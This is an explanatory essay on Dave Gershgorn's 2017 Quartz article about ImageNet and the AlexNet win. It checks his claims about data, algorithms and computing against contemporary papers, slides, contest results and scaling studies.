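# Dave Gershgorn's 2017 Quartz article on ImageNet and the origins of the deep learning boom

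## What the 2017 article says and the background it assumes

"The data that transformed AI research—and possibly the world" is an article by the journalist Dave Gershgorn, which the business news site Quartz ran on 26 July 2017. It is a history of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team first released in 2009. It also covers the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that the team ran from 2010 to 2017 using part of the collection. In 2012 a program from the University of Toronto, AlexNet, won the contest by a wide margin, and many people date the present boom in artificial intelligence from that win. Writers often cite Gershgorn for the view that data, more than algorithms, set off the boom, though his article also contains weaker versions of that view.

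Gershgorn, Quartz's artificial intelligence reporter, had worked there since August 2016 and had earlier been assistant technology editor at Popular Science, according to Roush's *Quartz's Gershgorn hired by Medium to write for its tech publication* (2019). His article came out on the day the contest ended. Li and Jia Deng, who had worked on ImageNet since he was a doctoral student, gave a talk on its past and future at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision (the branch of AI that deals with images). The tentative programme in ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) lists their talk at 9:05 a.m., right after the opening remarks of a workshop marking the last contest. (ILSVRC is short for ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, the contest's full name.) Gershgorn's article describes the talk as still to come. The Grainger College of Engineering (2017) at the University of Illinois,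 where Li had her first teaching job, posted a summary of the article the same day.

### Datasets, tests and neural networks

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, each paired with the right answer. In ImageNet, the examples are photographs and the answers are the names of things in them. Machine learning programs learn from such examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes by hand. Researchers divide the examples into a training set, from which the program learns, and a separate test set, which they keep out of training and use to measure how well the program does.

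The ImageNet challenge's training set held about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that entrants also received the test photographs without labels and submitted their programs' answers for marking. Entrants could compare versions of a program on a validation set of 50,000 other labelled photographs before submitting one.

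A benchmark is a test of this sort whose data and scoring rule stay fixed, so anyone can compare programs. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, likens the challenge to a closed-book exam. The organisers changed the data at first. In 2011, for example, they replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories because things like "New Zealand beach" were hard to locate within a picture. But according to the contest page, ImageNet (2017), they kept the data for the main task the same from 2012 until the contest ended.

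The scoring rule needs some care, because Gershgorn reports accuracy figures without explaining it. Each photograph carried only one label, though it might show several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the case of a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but has only the label "strawberry". A program has no way to tell which of the two the labellers chose. The organisers therefore allowed five answers per photograph. Suppose that a program returns, in order of confidence, apple, bowl, strawberry, lemon and fig. The right label is among the five, so the answer counts as correct, even though the program's first choice was apple. Had "strawberry" been missing from the list, the photograph would have counted as one error. Top-5 error is the share of test photographs that end in an error:

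error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of test photographs, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if answer j for photograph i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum over the five answers is 0 if any of them matches. A program that misses 2,700 of 100,000 photographs has a top-5 error of 2.7%, or a top-5 accuracy of 97.3%, which is Gershgorn's figure for 2017. His figure for 2010, 71.8%, corresponds to the 28.2% top-5 error that Russakovsky and colleagues list for that year's winner. A Quartz reader would naturally have taken both figures as the share of photographs that the program named correctly at the first attempt, but that share, called top-1 accuracy, is lower.

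AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a type of program that processes a photograph as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. The first layer passes many small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever the numbers match a particular pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so detects combinations of edges, such as corners or textures. Further layers respond to larger and more complicated arrangements. The last layer produces a score for every category, and the five categories with the highest scores are the program's five answers.

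The filters start as random numbers. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's output for each photograph with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The winning entries of 2010 and 2011, by contrast, ran a comparatively simple learning procedure on visual features that people had designed. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and a network with so many numbers to set needs a great many examples. This is a large part of why neural networks and large datasets come up together in Gershgorn's story.

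### Overfitting and underfitting

Gershgorn presents the idea behind ImageNet as Li's answer to a standard problem in machine learning. A program may match its training examples closely and still fail on new ones, which researchers call overfitting. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, compares it to a student who memorises the answers to past exam questions and freezes when given a new one. In the opposite failure, underfitting, the program is too simple to capture the pattern, so it does badly even on its training examples.

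Gershgorn describes both failures but calls the second one "overgeneralizing", which is not the usual term. Li and Deng's slides in *Where have we been?* call it "underfitting". Another textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *The Machine Learning Landscape*, uses "overgeneralizing" for the opposite failure, overfitting, and gives the example of a traveller who is cheated by one taxi driver and decides that all the drivers in the country are thieves.

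The slip matters somewhat because overfitting and underfitting have different remedies. For overfitting, O'Reilly recommends gathering more training data, simplifying the program and cleaning the data. For underfitting, it recommends a more powerful model, better features or fewer constraints, and doesn't list more data. Gershgorn's example illustrates overfitting. Five pictures of cats show only five camera angles and perhaps one kind of cat, whereas 500 give a program far more examples from which to work out what cats have in common. His reasoning is sound, but it doesn't cover underfitting, which is a matter of algorithms. Data and algorithms also depend on each other, since more data makes it reasonable to try a more complex model, according to Dive into Deep Learning.

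### The story and its three claims

In Gershgorn's account, Li noticed in 2006 that her colleagues were all trying to improve algorithms, and decided to improve the data instead. She based her plan on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and began work at Princeton in early 2007. Grant reviewers turned her down, and students would have needed 90 years to label the images. Then a graduate student told her about Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The first version of ImageNet, with 3.2 million images, appeared in 2009 as a conference poster that drew little notice. The team then set up a contest using ImageNet, with help from PASCAL VOC, an established European competition with only 20 categories. Researchers also found that training programs on ImageNet first helped them with other recognition tasks. In 2012 AlexNet, a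 deep neural network, won the contest by 10.8 percentage points. Rivals quickly copied it, and by 2014 all the high scorers were deep neural networks. Companies hired the winners, and many new datasets appeared.

Three claims run through this story, and they are easy to blur.

The neglect claim is that researchers undervalued data before ImageNet, and that data matters as much as algorithms. Gershgorn opens with the first half, describing what Li saw as the common belief in 2006, that a better algorithm would do better "regardless of the data". The second half comes in the quotation that ends the article, where Li says people now recognise that "the dataset is front and center in the research as much as algorithms". She is claiming equal standing for datasets, but her claim is largely about what researchers give credit for, since she has just spoken of "the thankless work of making a dataset".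 Someone could agree with her and still think that the decisive step in 2012 was a better algorithm.

Gershgorn writes that if a single event started the boom, "it would be the announcement of the 2012 ImageNet challenge results". The "if" allows that no single event did. The claim is also neutral between data and algorithms, because a neural network won and the contest used ImageNet's pictures. People who cite the article for the importance of data sometimes rely on this sentence, but it doesn't support that point.

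The article's boldest claim by far is about bigger data. Gershgorn writes that the winning accuracy rose from 71.8% to 97.3% in seven years, "effectively proving that bigger data leads to better decisions". He quotes none of his interviewees going that far. He is stating a general rule, whereas Li's closing remark is about the status of datasets. He also offers the contest scores as proof, although the training pictures for the main task did not change after 2012.

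It also differs from the argument that opens the article. Gershgorn reports that Li originally worried that even the best algorithm would fail if its data "didn't reflect the real world". Her concern was whether the data were representative, which size alone does not ensure. O'Reilly treats too little data and unrepresentative data as separate faults, and warns that even a very large sample can be skewed. A larger image collection than ImageNet already existed. TinyImages, from 2008, had 80 million small pictures from the internet, but nobody had checked them by hand, and Russakovsky and colleagues judged it less suitable for testing algorithms because of its many errors. Manual checking was part of what distinguished ImageNet, so "bigger data" is a poor summary. Readers could easily come away with an even blunter one, "It's not about the algorithm", which is the title under which the blog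 Eponymous Pickle reproduced the start of the article in 2017.

### The interviews and the reservations

Gershgorn quotes five people. Li conceived and led ImageNet, Deng helped to run it for a decade, and Alex Berg joined them to organise the contest. Ilya Sutskever created AlexNet with two colleagues. Matthew Zeiler won the contest in 2013 and built a company, Clarifai, on the result. All five either made ImageNet or did well in its contest, and Zeiler's firm had raised $40 million in venture capital by 2017. Their involvement doesn't make their accounts false, and few others could have described the project's early years. But Gershgorn quotes nobody from the losing teams in the 2012 contest, and nobody who worked on the speech recognition systems of the same period. The sceptics of 2009 appear only through Deng's memory of their remarks and Li's memory of the comments on her grant proposals.

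Not all of the five credit data. Sutskever praises the method: "Deep learning is just the right stuff." Gershgorn mentions that Hinton, AlexNet's senior author, had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and that research at the chip maker Nvidia had made them faster a few years before 2012. He adds that they were still no better than other techniques at that point, and that they needed much more data to be useful in the real world. This is probably the closest he comes to a full causal account, in which an old method, faster hardware and new data each contributed.

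Zeiler calls the 2012 contest "definitely what triggered the big explosion of AI today", but in the same email he concedes that there were "very promising results in speech recognition shortly before this". He says those results did not take off publicly to the same degree. On this reading, the contest was a trigger because people noticed it, and there is less reason to call it the first success of the new methods.

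The second reservation is Gershgorn's own. He writes that many people considered ImageNet solved, but only as a test of naming what is in a picture. A program that names an object does not know what it is for or how it interacts with its surroundings, and "doesn't actually understand what it's seeing". This somewhat weakens his earlier remark that the winning programs had surpassed human abilities. Li and Deng's slides give a human top-5 error of 5.1%, which they took from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of competing against a neural network on the same test. Among the human weaknesses they listed was "class unawareness", a disadvantage that has little to do with sight because it means not knowing or remembering which categories were available.

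### The talk of the same day

The slides and the article agree closely on the neglect of data. Li and Deng described their aim as moving the focus of machine learning for visual recognition from modelling to data, and added "Lots of data." They also quoted Alexander Wissner-Gross, who wrote in 2016 that datasets, not algorithms, might be the main limit on progress towards human-level AI. That goes further than Li's "as much as algorithms" in Quartz, though it is tentative and in someone else's words.

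Elsewhere the slides were more cautious than the article. Under the heading "A Deep Learning Revolution" they listed neural networks and GPUs, the graphics chips researchers use to train them. They also divided ImageNet's results into expected and unexpected ones. Li and Deng had expected a benchmark, breakthroughs in object recognition and dramatic changes in machine learning. They listed the return of neural networks ("Neural Nets are Cool Again!") as unexpected. The team had evidently built the dataset without knowing which algorithm would benefit from it. This detail, which Gershgorn's article omits, makes the success of 2012 look rather less planned.

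To show the value of more data, Li and Deng quoted a 2017 paper by C. Sun and colleagues rather than relying on the contest scores. Sun's team had found that each tenfold increase in training images still improved performance on vision tasks by about the same amount. On the slide before the quotation, Li and Deng pointed out that most researchers were still training on about one million of ImageNet's 15 million images.

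## How the participants' recollections compare with the written record

Gershgorn's history relies largely on what people told him five to ten years after the events. Papers, slides and contest results survive from the time, and several of his interviewees have since told the story again. These sources mostly confirm his account of what happened, but not some of his numbers and dates.

### Building ImageNet

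Gershgorn writes that Li came across WordNet in her reading, then met Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had long worked on it, during a visit to Princeton in 2006. According to Schwarz (2025), *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, which Princeton published, Li instead learned of WordNet from Fellbaum, whose office was next to hers from January 2007. In his 2024 history for Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee draws on Li's memoir and also writes that a Princeton colleague told her about WordNet. Li could have met Fellbaum in 2006 and become her neighbour a few months later, but she can't have first learned of WordNet both from her reading and from a colleague. None of the three claims in Gershgorn's article depends on which account is right, but the discrepancy is a reason for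 caution about the details.

Gershgorn also says the categories would range from pandas and churches to "abstract ideas like love". This is probably a mistake. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that announced the dataset, described it as linked to WordNet's concrete nouns. Lee reports in Understanding AI that Li removed verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth".

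The first plan was to pay undergraduates $10 an hour to find and label images. Gershgorn writes that this would have taken 90 years. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, a talk from when the project was still growing, set out a calculation for the checking alone:

40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

Li and Deng showed the same estimate on the day Gershgorn's article appeared, and Lee's figure, from the memoir, is more than 18 years. Gershgorn may have misheard "nineteen" as "ninety", or he may have been given an estimate based on working hours. The job would take 19 years if somebody clicked day and night, but the same 600 million seconds come to about 167,000 hours, or 80 to 90 years of full-time work for one person. At $10 an hour, the work would have cost nearly $1.7 million, and the plan was hopeless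 on any of these figures.

The team next considered letting programs choose the pictures. According to both Gershgorn and the 2017 slides, they gave this up because a dataset selected by programs could only be as good as the programs of its day. In reading notes on Li's 2023 memoir, *The Worlds I See*, Chan quotes a similar passage, in which the main objection to automatic labelling "wasn't technological but philosophical".

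The written record is at odds with Gershgorn's statement that the dataset took two and a half years to complete "even after" Li heard of the crowdsourcing service Mechanical Turk. Li dated the discovery of crowdsourcing to summer 2008. Her slides show no images in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. The 3.2 million images of the first release therefore took well under a year to label, and two and a half years fits the whole period from the project's start in early 2007 to the conference in June 2009. The difference matters because the project had made little progress for a year and a half, then grew rapidly within months once the team had found cheap labour on a large scale.

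The dataset was also incomplete in 2009. Deng and colleagues reported 5,247 categories so far and planned to reach about 50 million images within two years, but the project stopped at around 14 million.

Gershgorn says that two of Li's doctoral students, Deng and Olga Russakovsky, handled much of the work with Mechanical Turk. Deng's part is well documented, but Russakovsky is not named among the 2009 paper's six authors, on the project's poster for a vision science meeting, ImageNet (2009), or in the list of contributors in Li's 2010 talk. Schwarz says that Li and Deng recruited her after they had moved to Stanford. She became a leading organiser of the challenge and worked with Deng on a later method for labelling its images more cheaply, so Gershgorn may have merged two rounds of labelling. His version leaves out Wei Dong, the 2009 paper's second author.

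### The check on workers' votes

Gershgorn mentions "statistical models for Turker's behaviors" but doesn't explain them. Deng and colleagues describe a simple method that models the difficulty of each category more than the habits of individual workers.

The team collected candidate pictures by searching for each category's names on several image search engines. They added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category on average, most of them wrong. Workers then saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the category and marked the pictures that contained an example of the category.

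Workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about narrow categories. The obvious remedy is to ask several people about each picture and take the majority view, but a fixed number of votes would be wasteful for easy categories and too few for hard ones. So the team drew a random sample of pictures from each category and had at least ten people vote on each. From these votes they worked out how likely a picture was to be good after any given combination of early votes. For two categories the results included:

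| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |

For every remaining picture in the category, the researchers kept collecting votes until the probability that it belonged there reached a preset threshold. If the threshold was 0.95, a picture of a cat would pass after two yes votes, but a supposed Burmese cat would still need more after three. Gershgorn's example, in which two people are enough for a cat but a miniature husky might need ten, correctly shows that harder categories needed more votes. However, ten was the minimum number of votes for each picture in the sample, not a typical number for hard pictures.

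A separate group of people then checked 80 categories and found that, on average, 99.7% of the pictures were correct. Li also showed a more direct way the team dealt with careless workers, a quiz that made them prove they had read the definition. This was necessary for words like "keyboard", which can also mean a board with hooks for hanging keys.

The votes were useful for more than cleaning. The ImageNet poster measured disagreement about a picture as

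d = −(f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f))

where f is the share of yes votes. If all ten workers agree, d is 0. With eight yes votes out of ten it is 0.72, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the votes split evenly. The team averaged this over each category to study which concepts people find easy to tell apart, a question from psychology. ImageNet's makers had more in mind than training data.

### Did researchers neglect data?

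Most of the evidence for the neglect claim comes from Li and her collaborators. She told Gershgorn that she had won none of the federal grants she applied for, and that one reviewer's only praise was that she was a woman. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far". In the memoir passages in Chan, Li describes "nearly unanimous rejection" by colleagues. Russakovsky told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting.

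The claim has tended to become stronger with retelling. In 2017 Li said that "a lot of people" were paying attention to models. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022), Li and Krishna called the focus on data "fairly contrarian". By 2024 Li was saying that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". She also told the podcaster Ferriss, in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*, that big data was a hypothesis "everybody missed".

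Some other researchers also saw the value of more data. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman built 80 Million Tiny Images, the unchecked collection that ImageNet's makers thought too noisy, by searching the web for some 75,000 of WordNet's nouns. They had 73 million pictures by April 2007, more than a year before ImageNet had any. In early ImageNet slides, the challenge's organisers acknowledged that this collection had also used WordNet. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, published by Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira in 2009, the same year as ImageNet, argued that in language tasks such as translation, simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. That is close to Gershgorn's claim about bigger data.

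Deng and colleagues knew this argument well, and in ImageNet's founding paper they credited Torralba's group with showing that a very simple method works reasonably well if it has enough images, even noisy ones. The method finds the stored pictures most similar to a new one and takes a vote among their labels to identify what it shows. Deng's team repeated the experiment on 16 kinds of animal and got better results after removing mislabeled pictures. A more sophisticated method, used on full-resolution images, did much better again. It did worse when limited to 100 images per category, which confirmed that more data helped, but it still beat the simple method even when the simple method had the whole collection. The paper therefore already contained evidence that size wasn't the only factor, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of sharper pictures and a better method, which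 both contributed.

The other evidence of neglect is also weaker than it looks. Li was disappointed to get a poster slot, but CVPR did accept the work, and most papers at large computer science conferences appear as posters. The 2009 paper lists grants to Li from Microsoft and Google, and to her colleague Kai Li from the National Science Foundation and four companies. Gershgorn's remark that "the team didn't have money" is therefore too strong, though the memoir does describe two years of precarious finances. Her colleagues also used and valued datasets. Li's earlier dataset, Caltech 101, had only about 9,000 images, yet it became a standard benchmark, according to Understanding AI.

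They seem to have had a narrower doubt, about whether the algorithms of 2009 could make use of such a collection. Deng told Gershgorn that the objection was that if you can't recognise one object well, there is no point in trying thousands. This was reasonable, since the best accuracy was about 6.4% when Li's team tested existing methods on 10,000 categories. The first two contests brought so little progress that Li, in the memoir, wondered whether she had lost her bet. She also wrote that she "couldn't deny the validity" of her colleagues' criticisms.

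Deng told Schwarz that many computer scientists at the time studied data to index and search the internet, and that the bold hypothesis was that data could be used to build artificial intelligence. The distinction is useful but somewhat overstated, given what Torralba's group and the Google researchers were doing. The claim that the field neglected data is fairly accurate about prestige in computer vision and about the willingness to pay for millions of carefully checked labels, but the field had not overlooked the value of large datasets.

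### The 2012 margin

In the official results (ImageNet, 2012), AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, had a top-5 error of 15.315%, and the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had 26.172%. The difference is 10.857 percentage points, which rounds to 10.9 rather than Gershgorn's 10.8. His statement that AlexNet was "41% better than the next best" comes from dividing this difference by the runner-up's error, so it means that AlexNet made 41% fewer errors. Li and Krishna wrongly restated this as 41 percent higher accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy was 84.7%, about 15% higher than the runner-up's 73.8%.

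AlexNet's margin was remarkable by the standards of the contest. The best entries from Tokyo, Oxford, a Xerox and INRIA team, and Amsterdam had error rates between 26.2% and 29.6%. They still relied on hand-designed features, and none improved on the 2011 winner's 25.8%, although the categories had changed a little since then. According to a later ImageNet analysis, AlexNet beat the Tokyo team on nearly all categories.

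The Toronto team submitted two entries, a fact mentioned much less often. The winning one used extra training pictures from the full ImageNet collection. The other used only the photographs that every team received, and its error of 16.422% would still have won by 9.75 points. The extra data accounted for at most about 1.1 points of the winning margin, and perhaps less, because the two entries also combined different sets of trained networks. The remaining nine-tenths of the margin separated teams that had the same training pictures, so it must come from how they used them.

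Every team in the 2012 contest received the same photographs, so the result doesn't readily support the claim that data mattered more than algorithms. Nor does it show that data was unimportant, since so large a network might have failed badly on a small collection. To measure what the data contributed, researchers have to vary the amount of it and keep the method fixed.

### Where AlexNet came from

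Gershgorn's 2017 article has only one sentence on graphics chips, but they are central to his profile of Alex Krizhevsky, which Quartz published in June 2018. Krizhevsky had seen other researchers use the chips for an earlier type of network and thought they would also speed up networks with more layers. His code was already doing well on other tests in 2011, when Sutskever learned of ImageNet and realised that the code could "solve" the challenge. Training took five or six days, where it might previously have taken weeks or months. The team needed six months to match the best existing results and another six to reach the ones they submitted.

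The profile also complicates the 2017 statement that ImageNet "couldn't come at a better time" for Hinton and his students. Hinton at first resisted the project because he wanted networks that could learn without being told what was in each picture. He saw ImageNet's labels, which had taken so much work at Princeton, as a drawback.

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), the Computer History Museum's account, gives more detail about the engineering. Krizhevsky first wrote his code for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. He extended it to run on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever "thought we should do it" and Krizhevsky "made it work". CIFAR-10's pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with new labels added by hand, so the larger collection also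 contributed to AlexNet's success through a small, clean sample.

### Was 2012 the trigger?

Neural networks on graphics chips had succeeded before 2012. Hinton's group trained one to recognise speech in 2009, and Lee recounts in Understanding AI that Hinton was impressed enough to tell about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional neural network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image recognition contests. Li and Krishna are therefore mistaken in saying that a team applied such a network to object recognition "for the first time" in 2012. According to Hsu, DanNet's contests used smaller datasets, so its wins did not change the field as the 2012 result did.

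When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, many veterans of computer vision remained unconvinced, but Yann LeCun, who had pioneered convolutional networks, called it a turning point. Google bought the three AlexNet researchers' company within months for $44 million. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. The claim that AlexNet's contest result triggered the deep learning boom is well supported for computer vision and for the attention of large companies, but it is harder to defend for AI as a whole. Speech researchers were already making progress with the same methods, and nobody can say how long the rest of the field would have taken to notice without the contest.

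Li's later accounts give a more balanced explanation than the article's title. In 2024 she said that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time" in AlexNet: neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and computing on graphics chips. She described ImageNet's share to Ferriss as "one third of that, if you count the elements". The fraction shouldn't be taken as a measurement, since credit can't sensibly be divided among the three elements if the network needed all of them.

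The dates suggest something is missing from her list. Convolutional networks had existed since the late 1980s, Nvidia's programming tools since about 2007, and the challenge's training set since 2010. All three were available for the first two contests, but nobody entered a deep neural network until 2012. That entry also required Sutskever's guess that it would work and Krizhevsky's year of adjustments.

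### What the winners can tell us

Almost everyone who has described the dispute over data was on the winning side. They are reliable about their own reasons and about events that left other evidence, such as the switch to Mechanical Turk, but much less so about what their opponents believed. A colleague who told Li in 2007 that current algorithms couldn't use ten thousand categories may remember giving sound advice about the methods of the day, but in her story he is someone who did not believe in data.

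Journalists also tend to interview people whose projects succeeded. Other researchers in those years presumably risked their careers on unfashionable projects, met the same scepticism and failed, and no journalist has asked them about it. A history that starts from ImageNet's success will make the doubters look short-sighted, even if they had good reasons.

The interviews are most persuasive where the speakers concede something, as Zeiler did about speech recognition and Li did in claiming only a third of the credit. The reviews of Li's failed grant applications and of the 2009 paper would be better evidence than any interview of how widely researchers neglected data, because the reviewers didn't know how ImageNet would turn out.

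## Experiments and measurements on data, algorithms and computing power

Gershgorn's claim that bigger data leads to better decisions is the easiest of his three to check, because he bases it on the winning scores in the ImageNet challenge rather than on anyone's memory. The organisers recorded both the scores and the number of pictures used to produce them.

### Rising scores on the same pictures

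| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% | 71.8% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 97.7% |

A support vector machine learns boundaries between categories. Every winner from 2012 on was a convolutional neural network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the 2017 error as 2.25%, so Gershgorn's accuracy figure of 97.3% is slightly too low.

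The number of pictures in the contest hardly changed. Teams always had between 1.2 and 1.3 million training photographs, and from 2012 on the training photographs were identical. Russakovsky and colleagues count 1,461,406 labelled images in the 2010 contest and 1,431,167 in 2012, including test pictures.

The contest is a kind of natural experiment because its training photographs stayed the same while the results improved. AlexNet's entry trained without extra pictures had an error rate of 16.4%, and the winner five years later made 86% fewer errors. More data can't have caused that improvement. The networks' designs, the training methods and the available computing power all changed, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

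In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a post on Google's research blog two weeks before Gershgorn's article, Gupta (2017) argued for bigger datasets. He began from the fact that the field had been improving without them, pointing out that networks and computing power had grown every year since 2012 but that available datasets "have not scaled accordingly".

### Could AlexNet have worked with less data?

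Gershgorn could reasonably reply that the data was a precondition. AlexNet, with 60 million adjustable numbers, would probably overfit badly on a small collection. PASCAL VOC, the established European contest, had only 19,737 images in 2010. If nobody could have trained AlexNet on so few images, all the later gains on fixed data depended on one earlier increase in the amount of data.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's 2012 paper on AlexNet supports this reply, since they found that even the challenge's training set was too small for their network. They estimated that a choice among 1,000 labels carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits for setting 60 million parameters. They used two techniques to compensate. The first, data augmentation, makes altered copies of the training pictures. They cropped and mirrored each photograph to produce 2,048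 very similar versions, and wrote that without these copies, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. The second, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others.

They also measured the effect of several parts of the system:

| Change | Effect on error |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the middle layers | top-1 error rises by about 2 points |
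| Vary the colours of the training pictures | top-1 error falls by over 1 point |
| Use two graphics chips, instead of one with half as many filters in each convolutional layer | top-5 error falls by 1.2 points |
| Average the answers of five networks | top-5 error falls from 18.2% to 16.4% |
| Train one network, with an extra layer, on the full ImageNet release first | top-5 error falls from 18.2% to 16.6% |

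The last row is the closest the paper comes to testing the effect of more data. The full release had about 15 million pictures, some twelve times as many as the challenge. Training on it first cut the error by at most 1.6 points, since the extra layer presumably also helped. Averaging five networks, which required no new pictures, cut the error slightly more.

These tests compare a large dataset with a larger one, so they provide little evidence about what would have happened with a small one. The precondition argument is convincing, especially given the overfitting the three researchers saw, but they did not report training the same network on, say, 20,000 photographs. The argument also supports a more limited claim than Gershgorn's. It implies that a network of a given size needs enough data, but not that accuracy keeps rising as data grows.

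### Adding hundreds of millions of pictures

Testing the rule itself means deliberately changing the amount of data. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) did this in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, which Li and Deng quoted in their talk. The team used JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software assigned the labels using signals from the web, and about 20% of those labels are wrong. The team trained a standard 101-layer network on the collection for two months, using 50 graphics chips, and then trained it further on particular tasks.

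For object detection, which means finding and naming each object in a picture, they repeated the first stage with random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of images, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. Each tenfold increase in n therefore improves the result by about the same amount, b. Going from 10 million to 100 million images takes 90 million new ones, and the next improvement of the same size takes 900 million. On this evidence, more data leads to better results, but each equal improvement requires many more new images than the last.

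Extra training on 300 million photographs, about 250 times as many as in the challenge's training set, raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet only modestly, from 77.5% to 79.2%. A single AlexNet had reached about 59% in 2012, so better networks, better training and more computing had added about 18 points on the challenge's photographs alone, compared with 1.7 from the extra photographs. This comparison somewhat understates the value of data, because gains get harder as accuracy rises and the extra photographs helped more on other tests. On PASCAL VOC's detection test, for example, the score rose from 76.3 to 81.4.

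Sun and colleagues also found that deeper networks benefited more from additional data. In object detection, a 152-layer network gained 3 points from the larger collection, compared with 1.87 for a 50-layer network. An earlier team had trained on 100 million Flickr photos and seen performance level off, which Sun's team attributed mainly to smaller networks. A later survey, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), describes similar logarithmic gains from Instagram pictures, which again seemed to be limited by network size.

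Some of the apparent effect of data may be due to extra computing. Sun's team compared the samples after four complete passes through each, so the network with 300 million pictures also had about 30 times as much training as the one with 10 million. On the full collection, longer training alone raised the detection score from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. Still, the team thought their figures, if anything, understated the value of data, because they had used training settings developed for about a million images.

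The effects of a dataset's size and content are also hard to separate. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compares JFT-300M with a successor of nearly 3 billion images. A network trained on the successor did better even before it had processed as many images as JFT-300M contains. Until then, both networks had seen the same number of images, with no repeats, so the advantage must have come from which images and labels the larger dataset held. This result fits a rule about size less well than it fits Li's original worry about whether data reflect the real world.

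### How to divide the credit

If a network needs both a good method and a lot of data, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method scores 50 with a small dataset. Changing only the method raises the score to 52, and changing only the data raises it to 55. Changing both raises it to 85.

The total gain is 35 points, but the credit depends on the order of the changes. If the data comes first, it adds 5 points and the method then adds 30. If the method comes first, it adds 2 points and the data then adds 33. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average over all the possible orders:

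data: (5 + 33) / 2 = 19

method: (30 + 2) / 2 = 16

The two shares add up to the full 35 points. Data gets slightly more credit, but neither change does much alone. Of the 35 points, 28 appear only when both changes are present, and the calculation gives half of those to each. Saying that data was responsible for 54% of the progress would therefore be arithmetically correct but quite misleading.

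Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to real image recognition programs. They collected the accuracy, computing power, dataset size and date of more than a hundred of them, and fitted a formula in which top-1 accuracy P is the product of two terms:

P ≈ σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C rises with the logarithm of the computing used in training, and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Because the terms multiply, a shortage of either limits accuracy however plentiful the other is. Both C and D also rise with the year of publication, and this yearly rise is their measure of better algorithms. They then averaged over the six possible orders in which computing, data and algorithms could have changed. Three of their comparisons show how much the answer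 depends on the starting and finishing points:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

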